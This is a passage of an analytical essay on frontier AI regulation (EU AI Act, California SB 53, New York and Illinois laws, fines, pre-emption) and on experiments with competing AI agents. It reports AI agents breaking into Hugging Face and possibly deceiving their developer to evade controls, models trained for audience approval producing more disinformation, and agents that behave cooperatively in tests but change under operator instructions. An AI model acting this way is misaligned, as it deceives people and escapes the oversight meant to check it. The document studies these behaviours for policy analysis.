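In September Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. His November proposals contain a better reply to that accusation. He wrote that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed letting a company escape liability for harm by showing that it had followed the rules. A company seeking only protection would more likely ask for one federal rule to replace all the state laws, and for immunity if it complied.

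The charge is most convincing about fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A law can avoid much of this disparity by exempting small developers until their models reach a dangerous level, and Amodei's proposal targeted frontier companies. But a startup that reached the frontier would still have to pay these costs.

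A speed limit's effect on competition depends on whether the law caps the rate of progress or the level of capability. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on some measure of capability and a rival's score 80. If the law lets each improve by 10 points a year, the rival stays 20 points behind for as long as the law lasts. If the law instead forbids any model above 110 until researchers can show that such models are safe, the leader has to wait at 110 while the rival catches up.

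The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* comes close to the second kind of limit, since it defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified level are developed. Such a limit would also reduce the reward for being first, much as fixed shares of the catch did for halibut boats. Amodei's phrase "speed limit" sounds more like the first kind, though the certifications Holland & Knight describe would work more like the second. If Anthropic supported a limit that took away its own lead, the accusation of regulatory capture would be much harder to defend.

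### What if China does not slow down?

Trump's main objection to a slowdown was that "whoever wins AI, wins". If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer.

Amodei agreed that China must not get ahead, but replied that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up fairly little strategic advantage and could add a lot of safety. He also wanted to slow China through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

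How much the United States would give up depends on the size of its lead and how much it slows. Suppose American companies are a year ahead and drop to three-quarters of full speed while Chinese companies stay at full speed. The lead shrinks by three months a year and lasts four years. If American companies drop to half speed, it lasts two years. If export controls also held Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, the lead would not shrink, which explains why Amodei pairs the slowdown with controls on chips.

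Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation while keeping its export controls. The state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Because the controls would stay, China would gain no trade by cooperating, unlike the countries that joined the ozone treaty.

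The New Indian Express uses a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to make a related objection. In the model, a leader and a laggard each decide whether to pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the damage from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. A greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting in the model, but cutting its chip supply does not. A belief that the winner takes everything, like Trump's, leaves the least room for agreement.

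Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted an agreement. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground, where detection was much harder. Satellites could count the missiles that later treaties capped, but they can't measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor. That makes limits on speed the hardest to verify of Amodei's four possible agreements. Testing before release would be easier to verify, since inspectors would have a finished model to examine.

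The two governments have started with simpler steps. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation.

A hotline doesn't commit either country to slowing down, and each can decide what to report. But it could affect the race if Chinese officials heard about an incident like the Hugging Face break-in directly from the Americans who dealt with it, and American officials heard about Chinese incidents. In the Leuven model, the laggard stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, and reports of real accidents may do more to raise that fear than another round of chip controls.

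## AI laws with audits and fines in Europe and the American states

The White House Accord has no penalties, but laws in Europe and three American states impose fines for breaching some of the same duties. Caution is the better choice only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from defecting.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, to document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

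California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they find and handle catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example by escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use nearly the same definitions.

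| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | All providers; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
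| **Who checks** | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Emergency management agency; Attorney General; private auditors |
| **Highest fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
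| **Start** | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

The Illinois fines are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop one. The EU's Act comes closest, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, though it sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. The American laws mainly require disclosure, though they also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

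The state laws require companies to keep the promises in their frameworks but let them choose what to promise. A developer that skips a month of testing before a release breaks California law if it promised that testing in its framework, but probably not otherwise. A company with a detailed framework therefore risks more fines than one with a vague framework. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, almost two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

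The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. In all three states, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face. Under the wording of SB 53, that break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

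Rivals will learn little from the reports that companies file. Every three months or so, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which is where a hidden lead would be. But these summaries are confidential, and incident reports are exempt from public records laws. Rivals therefore lack the early warning that supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

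### Audits, and a shield that California dropped

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

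This gives outsiders more than the Accord does. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law and its own framework, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. An annual report may also reach rivals too late to help in an industry that releases new models every few months.

California and New York both considered compulsory audits. A version of California's SB 53 would have required them, but only from 2030, to give auditing firms time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists audits among the provisions that New York dropped. California instead passed two laws on voluntary auditing, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 requires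 a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

The original version of SB 813 offered developers substantial legal protection if they had their models certified, which the law firm Pillsbury described in 2025 as a "certification shield". If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

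The law as signed contains no such protection and does not require developers to hire an auditor. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a state standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the audit to the court as evidence of care, and the victim can presumably use any faults the auditor found.

Dropping the legal shield for certified developers removed the main reason to volunteer for an audit. It also removed the incentive for developers to seek the most lenient certifier and for certifiers to be lenient to win their business. A smaller version of this problem remains, because companies may still pay the auditors who assess them, though the payment can't depend on the outcome.

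### Would the fines deter anyone?

A hypothetical developer had worldwide turnover of €10 billion last year and has €30 billion this year. It skips a month of required testing and releases its new model a month early. The month's lead brings it €500 million in extra profit, a fifth of one month's current sales. These figures are invented, and a euro counts as a dollar throughout.

Article 101 of the EU Act caps the fine at 3 percent of the preceding year's turnover, or at €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. For this developer the cap is €300 million, which is 1 percent of its current revenue. The table shows the maximum fine multiplied by the chance of detection, in millions of euros.

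| Chance of detection | EU fine, cap based on last year | EU fine, if the cap followed this year's turnover | California fine for one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 30 | 90 | 0.1 |
| **25%** | 75 | 225 | 0.25 |
| **50%** | 150 | 450 | 0.5 |
| **100%** | 300 | 900 | 1 |

With the cap based on last year's turnover, a developer that skips the tests comes out €200 million ahead even if detection is certain, so better inspection cannot make the fine a deterrent. If the cap were based on current turnover, the fine would deter once the chance of detection passed 56 percent.

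A slow investigation could shrink the lag. In EU competition cases, the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision, not the one before the offence. If the Commission reads the AI Act the same way and decides a year after the breach, the cap would be €900 million. But by then the developer would have had a year to profit from its lead. Actual fines may also fall well below the cap, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

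The assumed €500 million may be too low. In Gan's baseline model, a month's delay reduces a racing company's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent. If the developer in the example were worth €300 billion, that would be about €8 billion, far more than either version of the cap. But Gan chose the reward for speed to fit an assumed race, so this estimate gives a reason to doubt that the fines are large enough but doesn't measure what a month is worth.

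A state fine of $1 million equals about 18 minutes of this developer's sales. Even if every violation were detected, canceling the gain would take 500 violations at California's maximum fine, or 168 at New York's rates. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor could count each false statement or late report separately, but reaching hundreds would be difficult.

Legislators had considered larger fines, but California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even a $30 million fine would have been small beside a gain of €500 million, so these cuts mattered less to the largest developers than New York's decision to drop its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

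A developer can lose more than the fine. If an attorney general proved that a company had lied about following its own framework, customers might leave and injured people might use the finding in their own lawsuits. California also protects employees who report dangers. Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. These protections make violations more likely to be detected, and so make every other penalty more likely. New York left such protections out of its law.

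### Taking away the market

The power to keep a model off the market is a stronger threat than any of these fines. Under Article 93 of the EU Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. If the EU accounted for a fifth of the example developer's sales, or €500 million a month, a three-month withdrawal would cost the developer €1.5 billion in sales, five times the highest fine. With a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected loss would be €500 million, about as much as the developer gained by skipping the tests.

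That somewhat overstates the deterrent, since lost sales are not all lost profit. But the loss grows with the company and needs no adjustment for last year's accounts. A regulator could also hold back a model until the developer had completed the tests it skipped. The developer would then gain no head start in that market, so it would have little reason to skip them. The shutdown order at Peach Bottom similarly cut off the plant's income until the owner had fixed the problems.

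If a provider refuses a withdrawal request, Article 101 again provides only a fine with the same cap, so the threat depends partly on companies' reluctance to defy the Commission openly. Hospitals and businesses may by then rely on the model, which would make officials slow to remove it. The developer can also still use a withdrawn model in-house to help build the next one. If its lead comes from automating research, as in Gan's model, losing European customers for a few months may not erase that lead.

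The state laws contain nothing comparable. New York's law does bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact details, not the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

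### Enforcement and conduct so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. Neither law appears to have led to a fine on a frontier developer by early December. The duties under New York's and Illinois' laws have not begun, and SB 813, which its author's office describes as a voluntary framework, takes effect in January.

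From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incident reports it has reviewed. Readers may therefore learn how many incidents occurred but not which company was careless.

The laws have changed companies' written commitments. Most leading developers signed the Commission's 2025 code of practice, which is one way to show compliance with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It is much harder to show that the laws changed how anyone builds or releases a model. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks, so a framework that one of them publishes today is weak evidence of the law's effect. Better evidence would be a company that had no serious framework before 2026 and now follows one, or an internal decision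 to delay a release because the framework required it.

The pauses of 2026 don't provide that evidence either, since OpenAI explained them in terms of safety and competitors, not a threatened fine. The laws may still stop companies from quietly abandoning what they already do, which such episodes wouldn't show. A developer that wants to drop a safeguard now has to change a public document and give reasons that investors, staff and rivals can read.

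### Can a company escape by moving?

The state laws largely avoid the danger Askell and colleagues saw in relocation, because they depend on where a model is used as well as where its developer works. They cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To escape them, a developer would have to give up some of the richest markets in the country. The EU Act likewise covers foreign companies that offer their models in Europe.

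Companies that can't escape a law by moving have more reason to get it changed. Jurisdictions can also still compete by relaxing or postponing their rules. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or judging who gets a loan. Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from a year later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

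Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards for complying weren't ready and that Europe was burdening its own industry. Opponents replied that people wrongly turned down by an algorithm would have to wait longer for protection. A company that had prepared on time bore costs that its slower rivals avoided, so it may wait to see whether the deadline for the next rule holds. The delayed duties concern particular uses of AI, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

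### Washington against the states

In the United States, the pressure on state AI laws has come from the federal government. Overriding state law, known as pre-emption, normally requires a federal statute, and Congress has not passed one on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

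The order cannot repeal a state law, but federal pressure has had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and the state replaced it with a weaker, notice-based law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote.

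Other states went ahead with their own laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the executive order, according to the National Law Review, and signed the final amendments in March. Illinois passed its law by votes of 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, as MeriTalk reports, and went further than California by requiring audits.

The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of rules are expensive and sometimes contradictory. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, gives the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He also argues, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and that some may withdraw from difficult states. His group estimates that pre-emption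 would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

The argument about small firms is stronger for rules on everyday uses of AI than for the frontier laws. A company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't need a framework under SB 53 or an auditor under SB 315, but it has to publish a simple report on each frontier model and disclose critical incidents. This exemption protects competition, but it could also let a new laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales train a model as powerful as its rivals' without meeting the full requirements. Such a laboratory might have more to gain than anyone from cutting corners to catch up.

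Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has left a gap and that states can try different approaches. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposes a broad override of state laws. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, which Fiefia objects "is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of overriding them.

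The state laws allow for a federal standard. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Newsom signed it, he wrote that California would need to align its rules if Congress adopted standards at least as strong, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime instead of its own only if the federal regime includes equivalent audits.

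### The position in December 2026

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state frontier laws.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of that clause. The federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state rules, an approach called "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

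A federal minimum would bind developers in every state without cancelling Illinois' audits. Stricter states could still add to it, so companies would not get the single rulebook they want. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Under the Senate's current rules, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so the bill would need some Republican support. It would need more if Trump vetoed it, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text, and it was unclear who would decide whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one.

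## AI agents competing under different rules

Laws and treaties act on companies, which decide what their AI systems are rewarded for. Training then strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Many of these systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf, and some must deal with agents that work for someone else. Researchers can give such agents new rules and replay the same contest hundreds of times, which allows cleaner comparisons than a fishery or a treaty does. But the games are simple, and many of the models are small or cheap.

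### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training a model to beat a competitor for the same audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between the versions, and El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

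El and Zou compared each trained model with its original on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. The table shows the results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model 55 percent of the time.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: share of harmful texts | Llama: gain | Llama: share of harmful texts |
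|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresentation** | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| **Elections: disinformation** | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| **Elections: populist rhetoric** | 3.0 | 26.69% → 29.87% | 4.9 | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| **Social media: disinformation** | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| **Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior** | 7.5 | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.4 | 0.98% → 1.37% |

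Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased with both training methods while the audience came to like its posts more, so winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood.

Some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. Under the first method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, which is about five more misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's sales gain was also only 0.08 points. The clearest trade-off is Qwen on social media, where a gain of 7.5 points came with about 32 more posts containing disinformation. The figures for sales and elections in El and Zou's summary are less useful because they pair the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another.

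The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the training rewarded only the audience's choice, so the expected penalty for deception, in the terms of the two-developer example, was zero.

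Real customers might supply some of that penalty by returning products or writing bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge may punish fabrication. The AI judge is another weak point. A human check of 20 examples for each type of harm mostly matched its judgments, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1 percent, which is larger than the whole effect in sales. El and Zou didn't test a remedy, such as deducting points whenever the judge found a false claim. They did run into one existing safeguard when OpenAI's service refused to train GPT-4o-mini for them because the job involved election content.

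### Agents that share a fishery

In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, AI agents fish from the same lake. The fish left after each round multiply, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can keep fishing as long as it leaves enough behind. Most groups took too much and destroyed the stock. Communication between agents was important for the groups that succeeded.

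In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents write their own rules, unlike in GovSim, where the experimenters wrote them. After each harvest, five agents discussed the situation and could propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and previewed its effects for the agents, and the proposal became binding if a majority voted for it. A law could cap catches, fine an agent, share out savings or expel a member.

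Each agent needed 7 fish per round and starved if it couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings. Rehm ran the game for up to 12 rounds with eight models, five times each, so every percentage in the table comes from 40 runs. A group counts as surviving if it lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it expelled someone.

| | Fish the lake can supply per round | Fish that five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
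|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plenty** | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Scarcity** | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Severe scarcity** | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

When resources were plentiful, the number of surviving groups rose from 21 to 30. This result is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035), but Rehm ran six such tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would appear significant by chance. After correction for this, *p* rises to 0.21. The improvement is plausible and fits Ostrom's findings about fishers who make their own rules, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more runs.

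Under severe scarcity, restraint alone could not feed all five agents. A supply of 28 fish feeds exactly four, so the group had to expel a member, find food elsewhere or let someone starve. Rehm gave some groups a treasury of 100 units, which they could use only by passing a law to distribute it. Group survival rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven surviving groups kept all five members. The treasury could cover the lake's worst shortfall of 7 fish per round, or 84 over the whole game, but nearly three-quarters of the groups that had it still failed. The treasury made it possible to limit the catch without anyone starving, but the agents still had to stop overfishing and agree on how to share the reserve.

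Letting the agents reason longer before they proposed laws and voted also raised survival to 27.5 percent, but the eleven groups that survived all did so in a different way, by reducing their membership. Giving one agent the power to pass laws on its own raised survival to 15 percent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### What the agents would vote for

Without extra reasoning, groups rarely passed laws to expel a member. When the preview named the victim, such laws made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. Rehm then took one expulsion law from a game and put different versions of it to a vote. It won 8 percent approval when the preview named someone who would leave at once, and 55 percent when the expulsion was delayed to a later round and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the agents mentioned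 the expulsion when explaining their votes on the delayed version, which suggests that most understood what they were voting for.

Instructions had an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, 91 percent of agents accepted their own expulsion after reading a note about their duty to the community, compared with 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest. An agent's willingness to sacrifice for the group is therefore a poor predictor of how it will act once an operator changes a sentence in its instructions.

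This matters for rules that rely on agents to restrain themselves. A company could deploy an agent that cooperates in tests and then instruct it to put the company first. To rely on the test results, a regulator would have to check the instructions in use as well as the model.

### Draining a reserve that they will need later

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model draw electricity from a shared store that partly refilled each round. They instructed each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as possible. The agents couldn't communicate or make rules. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

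After using their own batteries, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the store. When the store could replace that much, all three models kept it at a healthy level. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, the agents drained it almost completely within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The initial shortfall was under 2 kWh, about 5 percent of the 40 kWh that the agents used each night, some of which they could switch off. But the store refilled more slowly as it emptied, so the shortfall grew.

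The agents were draining a store that they would need themselves, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do under the same rules. These users preserved the store when they gave the next round a weight of 0.95, but at 0.90 they drained it much as the AI agents did. This weight is *d* in the repeated game between two developers. The agents may not have been impatient, because poor planning or a failure to understand how the store refilled would produce the same behavior.

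Of the three models, only Gemini did better with more reasoning. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, averaged over the game. With greater reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall dropped from 46 percent to 10 percent, while GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly.

### Agents that ignore the stakes

A fine or a reward can change an agent's behavior only if the agent responds to it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* with a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the fund ends below that, everyone risks losing whatever they have kept.

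The best choice for the group depends on the risk. At a 10 percent risk, players keep 36 units on average if they all pay nothing and 20 if they each pay their share. At a 90 percent risk, players who pay nothing keep only 4 on average, so paying is much better. Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every nonzero risk level. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying had no benefit.

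Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20.0 to 1.4. But at a 10 percent risk, both still paid about 20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its share at high risk. When the researchers asked separately which choice earned more, several models answered correctly but didn't act on the answer.

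People in the online AI race also didn't respond to a higher risk, though the risk mattered less in their game. The result for the AI agents means that an agent that contributes its fair share out of habit will resist some temptations to defect, but a regulator can't count on a larger penalty to improve an agent with a bad habit.

### Which agents people copy

Agents' owners may respond to payoffs even when the agents don't. A user who sees that a neighbor's assistant earns more can switch to the same model or copy the instructions. This selection can make a population of agents more selfish even if no agent chooses to become so.

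*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 512 users. Three models wrote strategies under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. The strategies then played against each other in groups, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. The table shows the groups' total payoff once the population had settled, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best).

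| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying for a shared benefit** | 65% | 4% |
| **Preventing a shared disaster** | 57% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 91% | 15% |

Group size matters in the first game because each unit a player contributes doubles in value and is then shared equally among the whole group. A contributor gets back half a unit for each unit contributed in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also have a better chance of containing only public-spirited agents, and such groups earn so much that other users want to copy them.

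Willis and colleagues mention a real case that resembles the large groups. Automated programs collecting training data for AI models overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline.

Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population can also favor cooperation. When six agents formed the entire population, copying favored Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed least. A free-rider always does better than the others in its own group, even if its failure to contribute makes the group miss its target. At a 90 percent risk, groups formed through this selection reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the model that filled the group was chosen at random. In a population of 30, copying favored Gemini at moderate and high risk, because users could also see the earnings of groups that had succeeded.

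These results are compatible because Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing each benefit, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and drew them from a larger population. An owner who compares agents only with their direct rivals is likely to pick one that exploits the others, but an owner who compares agents across many markets may notice that cooperative groups do better.

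### The mechanisms that helped

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of possible remedies. It uses 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, such as two defense ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each scenario has the structure of a standard game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and each model played against a copy of itself. In 61 percent of cases, the fifteen models chose the action that was best for both players taken together. In prisoner's dilemmas the average was 47 percent, but individual models ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

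Cobben and colleagues then added one of five mechanisms to the description of each scenario and tested six of the models:

- messages that the players exchange before choosing, without being bound by them;
- contracts that commit players to an action;
- contracts with a penalty for breaking them;
- payments from one player to the other that depend on what they do;
- a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player.

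All five mechanisms raised the average share of socially best choices from a baseline of 62 percent. The mediator helped most, with a gain of 31 percentage points, and contracts without penalties helped least, with a gain of 3. Across the mechanisms, DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 31 points and Qwen3 30B by 26, while GPT-5 Mini improved by only 4.

The mediator may have succeeded partly because developers train language models to follow instructions, and a recommendation looks much like an instruction. The mechanisms also existed only as text in a prompt, so no agent had to find a mediator it trusted or prove that someone had broken a contract. The real arrangements in earlier sections tended to fail at those steps.

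Contracts and messages made outcomes much worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. Once a model read that its opponent would swerve, it often drove straight on, and so did the opponent. A promise of caution can therefore lead a rival to race if racing is the best reply to caution and goes unpunished.

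Cobben and colleagues also found that models chose more selfishly when the payoffs were shown as numbers. In prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken, the share of socially best choices fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the numbers, models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that trades or bids on a company's behalf may spend much of its time working with such numbers.

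Repeated play and reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents recognize each other. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, compares four mechanisms across four social dilemmas. It found that cooperation that depended on repeated play weakened when an agent faced partners unlike itself. In the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't punish a particular cheat or reward a good record. Lasting identities might make reputation work there, but Willis and colleagues didn't test them.

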